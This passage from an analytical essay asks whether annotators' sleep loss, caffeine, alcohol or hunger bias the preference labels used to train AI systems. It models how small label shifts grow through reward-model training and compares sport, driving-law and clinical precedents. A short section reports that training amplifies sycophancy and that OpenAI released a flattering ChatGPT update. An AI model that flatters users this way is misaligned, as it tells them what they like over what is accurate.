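The researchers found that they could predict the number of lapses in all the groups from a single quantity, the total time that a person had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. If w is the number of hours awake each day, the total excess after n days is

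n × (w − 15.84).

The table applies this to the three groups after 14 days. For simplicity, it counts all time in bed as sleep.

| Hours in bed | Hours awake | Daily excess | Excess after 14 days | Lapses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.16 hours | 2 hours | Few more than at the start |
| 6 | 18 | 2.16 hours | 30 hours | About as many as after one night without sleep |
| 4 | 20 | 4.16 hours | 58 hours | About as many as after two nights without sleep |

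Someone who stays up for a whole night is about 24 hours over by the following bedtime, so the calculation roughly agrees with the last column. In the experiment, only the four-hour group became as impaired as people who had gone two nights without sleep, and only on attention and one test of working memory, not on arithmetic. People sometimes cite the experiment as showing that six hours a night is just as bad as two sleepless nights. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* traces this mistake to a sentence in the original paper's abstract that covers both restricted groups.

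The participants also rated how sleepy they felt. In the restricted groups, these ratings rose during the first few days and then hardly changed, while the lapses kept increasing. By the end, people who had spent four or six hours in bed each night were performing at their worst but rated themselves as only slightly sleepy. They had probably grown used to being tired and forgotten what being rested felt like.

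This is a problem for anyone who relies on annotators to report their own state. The online workers in the survey by Necka and colleagues said they were sleepy for about 12% of the time they spent on studies. If they had adapted to short nights in the same way, they could have been impaired for much more of that time. Someone who has slept six hours a night for years might honestly say they feel normal, and in one sense they would be right, because that is their usual state. As with a daily coffee drinker, it isn't obvious which state to treat as the baseline, although a short sleeper would probably perform better with more sleep.

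Even modest sleep restriction can slow people down. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) reports an experiment in which 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses increased steadily in the three-hour group. The five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed down for a few days and then settled at a somewhat slower speed, and three nights of eight hours in bed didn't bring them back to normal. The seven-hour result weakens the case for a simple rule based on the CDC's seven-hour recommendation, though the slowing was small and seven hours in bed is a little less than seven hours of sleep.

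People also differ greatly in how much a lost night impairs them. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions. Those who did badly the first time tended to do badly again, and these stable differences accounted for about two thirds to nine tenths of the variation, depending on the test. Two annotators who each slept four hours last night may therefore be impaired to very different degrees. An exclusion rule based on hours slept would treat them the same, and one based on how tired they feel could easily exclude the wrong person.

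### Matching hours awake to drinks

Most people would discard a drunk person's judgments, so it is useful to know how tired someone must be to be equally impaired. In a study published in 2000, Williamson and Feyer tested 39 people, mostly transport workers, at intervals during 28 hours without sleep and, on another occasion, after measured drinks that raised their blood alcohol to about 0.1%. After 17 to 19 hours awake, the participants did at least as badly on some tests as they did at 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. Later in the night, they did as badly as they did at 0.1%.

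The method is simple. Let f(b) be a person's score at blood alcohol level b, and g(t) their score after t hours awake. The alcohol level that matches t hours awake is the value of b for which

f(b) = g(t).

No single blood alcohol level corresponds to a long day awake, because the match depends on the person and the test. Suppose a person reacts in 400 ms when sober and rested, 450 ms at a blood alcohol level of 0.05% and 500 ms at 0.1%. If they take 450 ms after 18 hours awake, then 18 hours matches 0.05% for that person on that test. But the same person might remember a list of words after 18 hours awake as well as they do at 0.02%. The single figures given in headlines usually come from one test or an average.

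Drinking and tiredness can also produce the same score while affecting a person differently. A drinker might respond 50 ms late every time, while a tired person might respond normally to nine signals and half a second late to the tenth. Both would average 50 ms late, but their mistakes would be quite different. For preference labels, it matters more that alcohol can make people bolder, more sociable or more aggressive, which a reaction-time test doesn't measure.

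Some of the impairment may come from the late hour rather than the length of time awake. The participants reached 17 to 19 hours awake between about 10:30 p.m. and 1 a.m., when most people's bodies are preparing for sleep anyway. Someone who got up at midnight to start a shift might therefore not be equally impaired at 5 p.m., after 17 hours awake.

If a developer discards every judgment made at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, taking the match literally means holding tired people to the same standard of reaction time. Anyone who gets up at 6 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by 11 p.m., so the developer would also have to discard many judgments that healthy people make shortly before bed. That might be reasonable for a task that depends on vigilance, such as watching for rare errors in a long document, but it seems excessive for choosing between two short replies. If so, slow reactions aren't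 the main reason to discard a drunk person's choice.

The match does show that a single long day awake can impair people as much as alcohol does, on measures where alcohol's effect is serious enough for governments to restrict it. Nobody has shown anything similar for a missed lunch. The nearest thing to a dose-response for hunger is the decline in favorable parole rulings, which followed the number of cases more closely than the time since the judge last ate.

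### Slower answers and different answers

A half-second lapse in attention is dangerous for a driver but hardly matters to someone reading two chatbot answers at their own pace. Sleep loss would matter more if it made people misread the answers or changed which one they preferred. There is less evidence on this than on lapses, and much of it comes from people who had not slept at all.

In 2007, Killgore and colleagues gave 26 military personnel a set of moral dilemmas when they were rested and again after 53 hours awake. Sleep loss made them slower to decide dilemmas that involved directly harming one person to save others, but slightly faster on the rest, so general sluggishness can't explain the delay. It also changed some people's views on what was acceptable, though people with higher emotional intelligence scores changed their views less.

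Tempesta and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2012 with students who went one night without sleep. The students were about as willing to approve of harmful actions as they had been when rested. Annotators are unlikely to work through anything close to the first experiment's 53 hours without sleep, so the second is the better guide. It suggests that moral views are fairly robust to a single bad night.

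People may be more willing to punish others when they are exhausted. Anderson and Dickinson (2010) had 16 young adults play the ultimatum game for real money after 36 hours awake. The participants were more likely to reject an unequal split than when they were rested, even though rejecting it cost them money. In another game, they were less willing to trust a stranger. These are differences in what people decided, not in how fast they decided. It is harder to say whether the decisions were worse, since refusing an insulting offer can be a matter of principle.

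Sleepless people also seem to treat risk differently. Venkatraman and colleagues reported in 2011 that, after a night without sleep, volunteers choosing how to improve a gamble cared less about limiting losses and more about increasing gains. The change wasn't related to how much their attention had suffered. If that is right, a developer couldn't rely on a reaction-time test to find the people whose preferences had shifted. They couldn't rely on coffee to undo the shift either. In another experiment by Killgore and colleagues, caffeine did not improve sleep-deprived people's choices in a gambling task, although it is very good at keeping tired people alert.

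Few annotators work after a night without sleep, and many more have had a week of short ones. Two studies suggest that this milder debt can change choices too:

- Maric and colleagues (2017) found that a week of five-hour nights made young men take more financial risks. The men didn't notice the change. One night of no sleep at all did not have the same effect, so total deprivation may be a poor stand-in for ordinary sleep debt.
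- Dickinson and McElroy (2017) randomly assigned 184 young adults to a week of short or adequate nights and had them play games with real money. Those who were short of sleep were less generous, less trusting and less trustworthy, partly because they felt sleepier.

Other results are closer to zero. Lane and colleagues found only limited change in adolescents' gambles after restricting their sleep, and no clear effect of caffeine. Downey and colleagues estimated that sleep deprivation changed impatience by between −0.21 and 0.07 standard deviations. These effects are small and, if anything, point toward more patience. The study by Maric and colleagues had few participants, so it is weak evidence on its own.

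Evidence from courts is no more reliable for sleep than for hunger. Meier and colleagues cite Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), who found that American judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when people have typically lost some sleep. But Spamann reanalysed the federal sentencing data in 2018 and found that the result did not hold up. An hour of lost sleep is very little by laboratory standards, and it would be odd if it visibly affected sentencing when a whole night without sleep barely changes students' moral judgments.

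The main reason to take sleep loss seriously is its effect on attention. A tired annotator who stops concentrating halfway through a long answer may miss an error in its last paragraph and sincerely prefer the wrong answer. Lapses in attention matter much less when the replies are short and differ only in tone. For those replies, the studies of generosity and trust are more relevant, and they suggest that a tired person might be a little less charitable. That might lead them to prefer a blunt answer to a warm one, but this is only a guess, and a tired person who wanted sympathy might well choose the warm one.

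## How much can everyday states bias what a system learns?

A mild state that most feedback givers share could bias a system more than a severe state that affects only a few. The calculation is simple, but nobody has measured its inputs. Under one set of guesses, caffeine causes slightly more bias than drunkenness, but discarding labels from caffeinated people is much more likely to make the result worse than discarding labels from drunk people.

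### A shift that more labels don't remove

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the bias with two quantities. One is f, the share of labels that people give while in some state. The other is the state shift, δ. If people at baseline prefer the warm answer with probability p, the average over all labels is

(1 − f)p + f(p + δ) = p + fδ.

If a fifth of the labels come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the warm answer, the overall rate of choosing it will be 3 points too high, however many labels there are. The shift can also differ between questions, and might be large for replies to a grieving user but zero for replies about a spreadsheet formula.

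Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed the model as a hypothesis about distressed raters, and their values of f (0.1 to 0.2) and δ (0.10 to 0.15) are only illustrative. The equation works for any state, so we can apply it to coffee and alcohol, but all the inputs below are illustrative too.

Suppose people give 80% of labels after having caffeine and 4% while drunk, and that caffeine shifts their choices by one percentage point and drunkenness by 15. The shares roughly match American survey figures for caffeine and online workers' reports about alcohol and other drugs, but the shifts are guesses.

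| | Share of labels, f | Shift, δ | Effect on the average, fδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Drunkenness | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

Under the guesses used here, caffeine moves the average a third more than drunkenness does, although it affects each judgment only a fifteenth as much. If caffeine shifted choices by less than 0.75 points, drunkenness would move the average more. Existing experiments, including the gambling trial by Lane and colleagues, are too small to show whether the shift is above or below 0.75 points.

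Detecting a small effect of caffeine would take a very large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 39,000 judgments made with caffeine and as many without. For a 15-point shift, they would need about 175 of each. People can notice an effect of that size without an experiment, which may be partly why they are much surer about alcohol than about coffee.

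### From the labels to the system's answers

A reward model that fits the shifted average exactly learns a reward gap that is wrong by

Δr = ln[(p + fδ) / (1 − p − fδ)] − ln[p / (1 − p)].

If people at baseline like both answers equally (p = 0.5), Δr is 0.032 for caffeine and 0.024 for drunkenness. For comparison, a 73% preference for one answer corresponds to a gap of 1. The next stage of training can enlarge these small errors.

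When developers train the system to score well with the reward model, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved beforehand. Let λ be the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, where training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, an error of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

exp(Δr / λ).

A weaker penalty therefore lets a small error in the reward have a larger effect. In the documentation for its training software, the AI company Thinking Machines describes a penalty of 0.01 as light, 0.05 as moderate and 0.1 or more as strong. The table shows how often the system would give the favoured one of two answers after training, if it would otherwise give both equally often.

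| Penalty, λ | With the caffeine bias | With the drunkenness bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% |

With a moderate penalty, a shift of 0.8 percentage points in the labels becomes a shift of about 15 points in the answers. These figures are rough because the strength of a given penalty λ depends on the scale of the rewards, which developers can choose freely. Real training also stops short of the ideal balance, and a reward model that learns from many pairs at once won't fit any one of them exactly.

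The same process also enlarges genuine preferences, which are usually much stronger than the bias. Suppose 60% of people at baseline prefer the warm answer. With a moderate penalty, the system would end up giving that answer more than 99.9% of the time, even with a caffeine bias of 0.8 points toward the blunt answer. So a small bias matters mainly when the average preference is close to even.

This is reassuring if people barely care which answer they get. But an even split can also mean that half of them strongly want warmth and half strongly want bluntness, in which case a slight bias would decide which half the system disappoints.

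Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this process for a different bias, raters' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. They proved that training makes a trait more common when, among the answers the system would already give, those with the trait tend to earn higher rewards. The size of the increase depends partly on how varied those answers are. If a system is already warm 99% of the time, a bias toward warmth can make it only slightly warmer overall.

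They also tested the idea on existing reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a system write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less likely to on the rest.

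This is good evidence that training can enlarge a bias already in the reward, but it doesn't show that caffeine or hunger introduces one. A preference for agreement is also probably much stronger than any effect of a cup of coffee.

A bias that nearly everyone shares is hard to catch before release, because the people who check the system may share it. OpenAI tested its sycophantic ChatGPT update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point about reward models, which developers usually test by checking whether they predict labels held back from training. If the same raters gave those labels in the same state, a biased model will pass.

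### Annotators who work under the same conditions

Companies often employ annotators in large groups with the same managers, schedule and instructions. People in one group may therefore give more similar answers than people picked at random, and each extra person adds less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so if each person gives one label, the 1,000 labels are worth only about 48 independent ones. On an evenly split question, the random error rises from about 1.6 percentage points to 7.2.

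Hiring more people into the same groups would hardly help, and adding new groups would help more. At this correlation, a group of 200 gives as much information as 9.6 independent people, and a group of 2,000 gives as much as just under 10.

Nobody has measured this correlation among people who give preference labels, and everyday states probably can't produce one as high as 0.1. Suppose each group works in its own office, and everyone in an office is either hungry or fed. If a share f of the offices is hungry, the correlation that hunger creates is about

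ρ = f(1 − f)δ² / (p(1 − p)).

If half the offices are hungry, opinion is evenly split and δ is a generous 0.05, then ρ is 0.0025. The design effect is 1.5, so 1,000 labels give about as much information as 670 independent ones. Hunger would have to shift choices by about 32 percentage points to produce a correlation of 0.1. Training, instructions and local culture are more likely sources of a correlation that large.

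Hunger shared by people in only some offices therefore makes the average less certain, and labels from more offices will help. If people in every office drink coffee all day, caffeine creates no differences between offices but still shifts the average by fδ, and adding offices with the same habits won't correct it.

Timing may affect how similar people's labels are, but the evidence is weak. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

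Another explanation is more likely than a shared state. The widely spaced labels came mostly from later batches, when the students had coursework deadlines and two of them had begun to give the same label many times in a row. Students who reached the same tweet in the same minute may also have been talking to each other.

### When would excluding people reduce the error?

Discarding the affected labels removes the bias but leaves fewer labels, so the random error grows. Suppose a developer collects n labels for one comparison and wants to know p, the judgment people would make if the state had no effect on them. (Whether this is the right thing to want is a separate question.) The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the random variance. If the developer keeps every label, it is about

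(fδ)² + p(1 − p) / n.

If they discard the share f, the bias disappears but only (1 − f)n labels remain, and the squared error is

p(1 − p) / ((1 − f)n).

The second figure is smaller than the first when

n > p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)δ²).

With an even split of opinion and the same illustrative inputs, exclusion starts to reduce the typical error at about 15,600 labels per comparison for caffeine and about 290 for drunkenness. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the expected squared error.

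| Labels per comparison | Caffeine: keep all | Caffeine: exclude | Drunkenness: keep all | Drunkenness: exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 35.4 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With 1,000 labels, excluding people who have had caffeine removes a bias of 0.8 points, but it leaves only 200 labels and doubles the typical error. Excluding drunk people removes only 40 labels, so it makes little difference until the dataset is large. Drunkenness shifts labels much more than caffeine does, but most of the practical difference comes from how few labels the developer would lose by excluding drunk people.

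Few developers would collect 15,600 labels for one pair of answers, but a reward model learns from many pairs at once. If 50,000 comparisons each compare a warmer reply with a blunter one, they all affect how much the model rewards warmth, so the relevant n is closer to 50,000 than to one. The caffeine bias can therefore matter in a very large dataset even if each pair has few labels.

The developer could also replace the discarded labels, which would keep the random error the same but cost money. The developer would have to collect about 4% more judgments in total to replace labels from drunk people, and five times as many to replace labels from people who have had caffeine.

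All this assumes that the people who remain would give the same answers, on average, as the people excluded would give if the state had no effect on them. If d is the difference between those two averages, excluding a share f leaves a new bias of

f × d.

Exclusion therefore backfires, even with unlimited labels, when d is larger than δ, which means that the people who remain differ from the whole pool by more than fδ. For caffeine, that limit is only 0.8 points.

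Suppose 53% of people who avoid caffeine prefer the warm answer, and 50% of caffeine users would prefer it if caffeine had no effect on them. If 80% of raters use caffeine, the true average is 50.6%. Keeping everyone gives 51.4%, because caffeine adds 0.8 points. Excluding the caffeine users gives 53%, which is three times as far from the true average. People who avoid caffeine differ from other people in age, religion and health, so a 3-point difference in preference would not be surprising. Some of the people who pass the exclusion rule would also be regular users in withdrawal, which may shift their preferences too.

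This problem is much smaller for drunkenness. Exclusion would do more harm than good only if drinkers and non-drinkers differed by more than 15 points when sober. The developer can also discard a label someone gave while drunk and have them judge the same pair the next day, whereas a daily coffee drinker can't easily come back in an unaffected state.

Even a rule that seems to remove only careless work can change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters scored the requests about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

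It isn't clear that the new verdicts were better. The link between consistency and severity may be partly an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such a filter would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits did little to explain who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily predict which opinions a filter would remove.

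### Compared with ordinary inconsistency

People often answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so a one-point shift is small compared with the usual variation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this day-to-day variation. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose one patient in each pair to receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained.

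Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' left-right positions to make the repeats harder to recognise. Participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed all the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Changed answers were more common among people who considered more features and, to a smaller degree, among people who took longer to decide. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The 404 participants were probably more diligent than the people who dropped out or failed the checks, so ordinary annotators could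 be less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues mention tiredness and time of day as possible reasons people changed their answers, but they had no information on why any particular person did. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change if it came from tiredness and learn from it if it came from reflection, but couldn't tell which it was from the choices alone.

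The inconsistency also affected models trained on the answers. With one common method, which fits a separate model to each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict the answer of a person who answers the same question both ways.

People may be even less consistent when they judge chatbot answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. The sample is too small to be sure of that difference, and some people who changed their answer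 may only have switched to rating the replies about the same. Still, a mild state such as tiredness would be most likely to change someone's choice when their preference is slight.

Random inconsistency narrows the gaps between rewards without changing their order, but even a small bias can reverse a close ranking. Suppose 49.7% of people prefer the warmer of two answers, and a state the raters share adds 0.8 percentage points. The measured figure is then 50.5%, so the warmer answer ranks first even though a slight majority of people prefer the other.

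Repeating questions would not reveal a bias like that in someone who is always in the same state. If a person drinks coffee before every session, caffeine affects all their answers equally, so they look consistent. The 6 to 20% that Keswani and colleagues found may include the effects of states that varied, such as hunger or tiredness after a bad night, but it can't include those of constant states.

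Measuring agreement between people doesn't reveal the effect either. This is the main finding of *It's Up to Interpretation*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, in which different emotional states led to different preferences that the usual agreement statistics could not distinguish from random noise. But the annotators were language models, so the study is poor evidence about how much mood changes human judgments. The models may have been reproducing common beliefs about how an angry or anxious person would choose.

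The point about agreement doesn't depend on those models. Suppose half of all annotators are in a state that makes them choose the warm answer 60% of the time, and the other half are in a state that lowers this to 40%. Two annotators picked at random agree half the time, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. Two in the same state agree 52% of the time and two in different states 48%, but nobody can calculate those figures without knowing who was in which state.

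## Where have other institutions drawn the line?

Other institutions seldom disqualify people for having had caffeine or nicotine, or for being hungry or tired. When they do set a limit, it usually depends on what officials can measure and what the public will accept, as well as on evidence of harm. Blood pressure measurement, in which clinicians control the conditions of the reading and turn nobody away, is probably the most useful precedent for AI feedback.

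### Caffeine in sport

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) restricted caffeine in the 1980s to keep competition fair. Laboratories could easily detect other stimulants by then and, according to the German Sport University Cologne, athletes were increasingly trying large doses of caffeine instead. The IOC wanted to stop such doses without banning coffee, so it set a limit of 12 micrograms of caffeine per millilitre of urine. The National Coffee Association's *Can Olympic Athletes Have Caffeine?* (2018) equates that limit to about eight espressos over a few hours.

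Very few athletes exceeded the limit. Of 11,361 urine samples from doping controls between 1993 and 2002, 74% contained caffeine but only 16 were over 12 micrograms. The American sprinter Inger Miller lost a bronze medal from the 1999 world indoor championships because she tested positive for caffeine. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Miller admitted having some coffee that day but said she also drank several Cokes, provided by a sponsor, after competing. Cola drunk after a race can raise the caffeine in a later urine sample without having improved the athlete's performance.

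A urine test is a poor guide to how much caffeine a person has taken. Only a few per cent of the caffeine leaves the body unchanged, and its concentration in urine depends on how much fluid the person has drunk, how fast they clear caffeine and when they give the sample. If two athletes took the same dose six hours earlier, one could have twice the reading of the other just because they clear caffeine more slowly.

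Even a perfect measurement of the dose wouldn't have separated doping from social use. Cyclingnews' *Caffeine to be restricted again?* reports that the Australian Institute of Sport suggested athletes use 70 to 150 mg and found no evidence that higher doses helped more. A cup of brewed coffee has 40 to 110 mg. Eight espressos, at about 60 mg each, have 480 mg, more than three times the top of the suggested range. An athlete could therefore get the full benefit while staying far below the limit. Laboratories also can't measure why someone drinks coffee, and a person who drinks it to race faster may take the same dose as one who just likes it with breakfast.

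The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) removed caffeine from its list of banned substances in January 2004. The National Coffee Association cites a WADA spokesperson's explanation that caffeine no longer met at least two of the three criteria for a ban: that a drug can improve performance, that it is a risk to health, and that it violates the spirit of sport. Another common explanation is that officials couldn't use the urine limit to distinguish social use from doping. Both may be true. There was already good evidence that caffeine helps endurance, so WADA presumably decided that caffeine didn't meet the other two criteria. Experiments on athletes couldn't settle whether a drug violates the spirit of sport, because that depends on what people think sport is for.

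Removing the limit made little visible difference to how many athletes exceeded it. Van Thuyne and Delbeke (2006), in *Distribution of Caffeine Levels in Urine in Different Sports*, measured caffeine in samples from 4,633 athletes in 2004. Only six were above the old limit, about the same proportion as before. But in *Caffeine consumption amongst British athletes* (2008), 59.9% of 287 cyclists and 32.6% of 193 track and field athletes reported taking caffeine to improve their performance. These were volunteers, so the figures may be too high for athletes in general.

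Caffeine has been monitored since it came off the banned list. Nicotine was absent from WADA's *The 2004 Monitoring Program*, but *The 2026 Monitoring Program* (2025) includes both drugs, in competition only. According to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List*, monitoring carries no penalties, though the data may influence later decisions about bans.

Some sporting bans also depend on the task. The Athletics Integrity Unit notes that beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce trembling, are prohibited only in disciplines where they may improve control or steadiness. They can therefore disqualify a shooter but not a marathon runner. The same reasoning would apply to a smoker who is craving a cigarette, since the craving could affect how they judge advice on quitting but probably not which of two poems they choose.

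### Alcohol, tiredness and driving

Drink-driving laws are meant to prevent crashes, and police enforce them by measuring alcohol in the breath or blood. Countries have set different blood alcohol limits. The UK adopted 0.08% in 1967, and Scotland lowered its limit to 0.05% in 2014. Most American states use 0.08%, but Utah uses 0.05%. Sweden's limit is 0.02%, and Hungary's is zero.

The evidence that drinking makes driving more dangerous is strong, but it doesn't determine what the legal limit should be. Blomberg and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a driver is about 1.4 times as likely to crash with a blood alcohol level of 0.05% as when sober, 2.7 times at 0.08% and 4.8 times at 0.10%. Because the risk rises smoothly, a government has to decide how much of it to tolerate and how many people to punish for driving home after a glass of wine. A driver can have a drink or two and stay under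 a limit of 0.08%, but can drink little under Sweden's limit.

Politics also affects where the line is drawn. In 2000, the US Congress decided to withhold some road funding from states whose blood alcohol limit for drivers was above 0.08%, and by 2004 every state had complied. New Jersey's limit was 0.10% in 2003, so a driver there with a level of 0.09% was under the limit that year and over it the next, although alcohol affected them no differently.

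New Jersey treats tired drivers more leniently. In 1997, a driver who had been awake for 30 hours swerved across three lanes and killed a 20-year-old student, Maggie McDonnell. The driver received the maximum fine for reckless driving, $200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Jersey Targets Sleepy Drivers in Deadly Crashes*. In 2003, the state passed "Maggie's Law", which lets prosecutors charge sleep-deprived drivers with vehicular homicide if they kill someone. The charge carries up to ten years in prison.

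New Jersey lawmakers weakened their rule on drowsy driving while drafting it. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 1347* (2002), which shows the bill's amendments, originally defined driving while knowingly fatigued as reckless and "fatigued" as having gone more than 24 hours without sleep. Legislators first changed this so that proof of being awake that long, or of falling asleep at the wheel, "shall" give rise to an inference of recklessness. They then replaced "shall" with "may", but kept "shall" for proof of intoxication. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Death by auto or vessel* (2023) still uses "may" for sleep. Under the New Jersey Courts' standard jury instructions, jurors never have to draw the inference. GHSA's *Drowsy Driving*, a summary by an association of state highway safety offices, still describes the stricter rule that lawmakers dropped.

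New Jersey law treats tired drivers more leniently than drunk ones, and measured harm doesn't explain the difference. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported an estimate by the motoring organisation AAA that someone awake for 24 hours drives about as badly as someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.10%, then New Jersey's legal limit. Experiments on how alcohol and sleep loss affect reactions have produced broadly similar results. Yet driving at that alcohol level was illegal in itself, while Maggie's Law applies to a tired driver only after a fatal crash. ISHN's *New Jersey law targets sleepy drivers* (2003) notes that police would not pull people over under the law for falling asleep at the wheel.

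Enforcement probably explains much of the difference. Police can test a driver's breath for alcohol in a few minutes, but no roadside test shows how long someone has been awake. In the 1997 case, the authorities knew because the driver told them, and a driver with legal advice might have said nothing. Custom probably matters too, because nearly everyone has driven while tired and many people can't avoid it after a night shift. As of March 2024, GHSA listed only one other state, Arkansas, with a law expressly covering drowsy drivers who hurt or kill someone.

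Regulators have found it easier to limit working hours than tiredness. American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and most must record their driving time electronically. An inspector can check this without judging how tired a driver is, though the rule doesn't ensure that the driver has slept. Employers of annotators also know how long their annotators' shifts are and could limit them in the same way.

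### Diagnosing caffeine intoxication

In the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, a diagnosis of caffeine intoxication requires both recent caffeine use, typically well over 250 mg, and at least five of twelve signs, such as restlessness, nervousness, a flushed face, muscle twitching, a fast or irregular heartbeat and rambling speech. The signs must cause significant distress or impair the person's social life, work or other important activities, and another illness must not explain them better.

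The diagnosis is meant to identify people who may need help, so it doesn't cover ordinary use. It also accounts for tolerance, which an exclusion rule based on dose would not. Someone who has 400 mg of caffeine every day and feels fine isn't intoxicated, but someone who rarely has caffeine could be after the same amount.

The manual also lists caffeine withdrawal as a diagnosis, with its own symptoms and the same requirement of distress or impairment. For tobacco, it includes withdrawal but not intoxication. A developer who copied this approach would worry at least as much about regular users who had gone without caffeine or nicotine as about people who had just had a coffee or a cigarette.

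But the diagnosis would be a poor test for bias in preference labels. A shift of one percentage point could matter if most feedback givers shared it, yet it would probably come with no diagnosable symptoms. The impairment requirement would help find people who cannot do the task, which is a different problem.

### Waiting before a blood pressure reading

In a 2017 guideline, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommend that patients avoid caffeine, exercise and smoking for at least 30 minutes before a blood pressure reading, empty their bladder, and then sit quietly for more than five minutes. A nurse can ask a patient who has just smoked to wait, but smokers can still have their blood pressure measured.

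The aim is to make readings comparable. Doctors use them to decide whether someone needs treatment, and a reading taken just after a patient has climbed the stairs would be misleading. The guideline also recommends averaging at least two readings on each of at least two occasions, which reduces the remaining random error.

Waiting half an hour before a blood pressure reading makes more sense for smoking than for caffeine, because blood nicotine drops soon after a cigarette while caffeine is still rising. A patient who waits 30 minutes after finishing a coffee may therefore have their blood pressure taken when their caffeine is at its highest. Waiting until the caffeine had gone would take most of a day and put regular users into withdrawal. Thirty minutes seems to be a round number that patients and clinics can manage, and for caffeine it probably standardises the reading less than people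 assume.

Standardising conditions can give a different result from excluding people, even when both are meant to remove the same state. Suppose 250 of 1,000 annotators are hungry because they missed lunch, and 50% of them prefer the warm answer to the panicking user. After eating, 52% of them would prefer it, compared with 60% of the other 750, perhaps because people who miss lunch tend to be busy and like short replies. If the developer wants to know what all 1,000 people prefer after eating, the right answer is 58%. Feeding the hungry annotators first would give that figure, while excluding them would give 60%.

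| What the developer does | Share preferring the warm answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone as they are | 57.5% | 0.5 points too low |
| Excludes the hungry people | 60% | 2 points too high |
| Gives everyone lunch first | 58% | None |

In this example, excluding hungry people makes the error four times as large because it also removes busy people's opinions. Giving people lunch removes the effect of hunger without losing anyone's opinion. The developer still has to decide that the opinions people hold after eating are the ones to measure. A good night's sleep is also much harder to provide than lunch.

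### Jurors who drank and took drugs

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tanner v. United States* (1987) concerned jurors' alleged drinking and drug use during a trial. Anthony Tanner and William Conover were convicted of fraud over contracts to build a road for a Florida power company. The day before they were due to be sentenced, Tanner asked for a new trial because a juror had told the defence that several jurors drank at lunch and slept through the afternoons. Another juror, Daniel Hardy, later said that seven jurors drank during breaks, with four of them sharing up to three pitchers of beer and the foreperson drinking a litre of wine on each of three occasions. He also said that four jurors regularly smoked marijuana, two took cocaine, and one sold another a quarter of a pound of marijuana.

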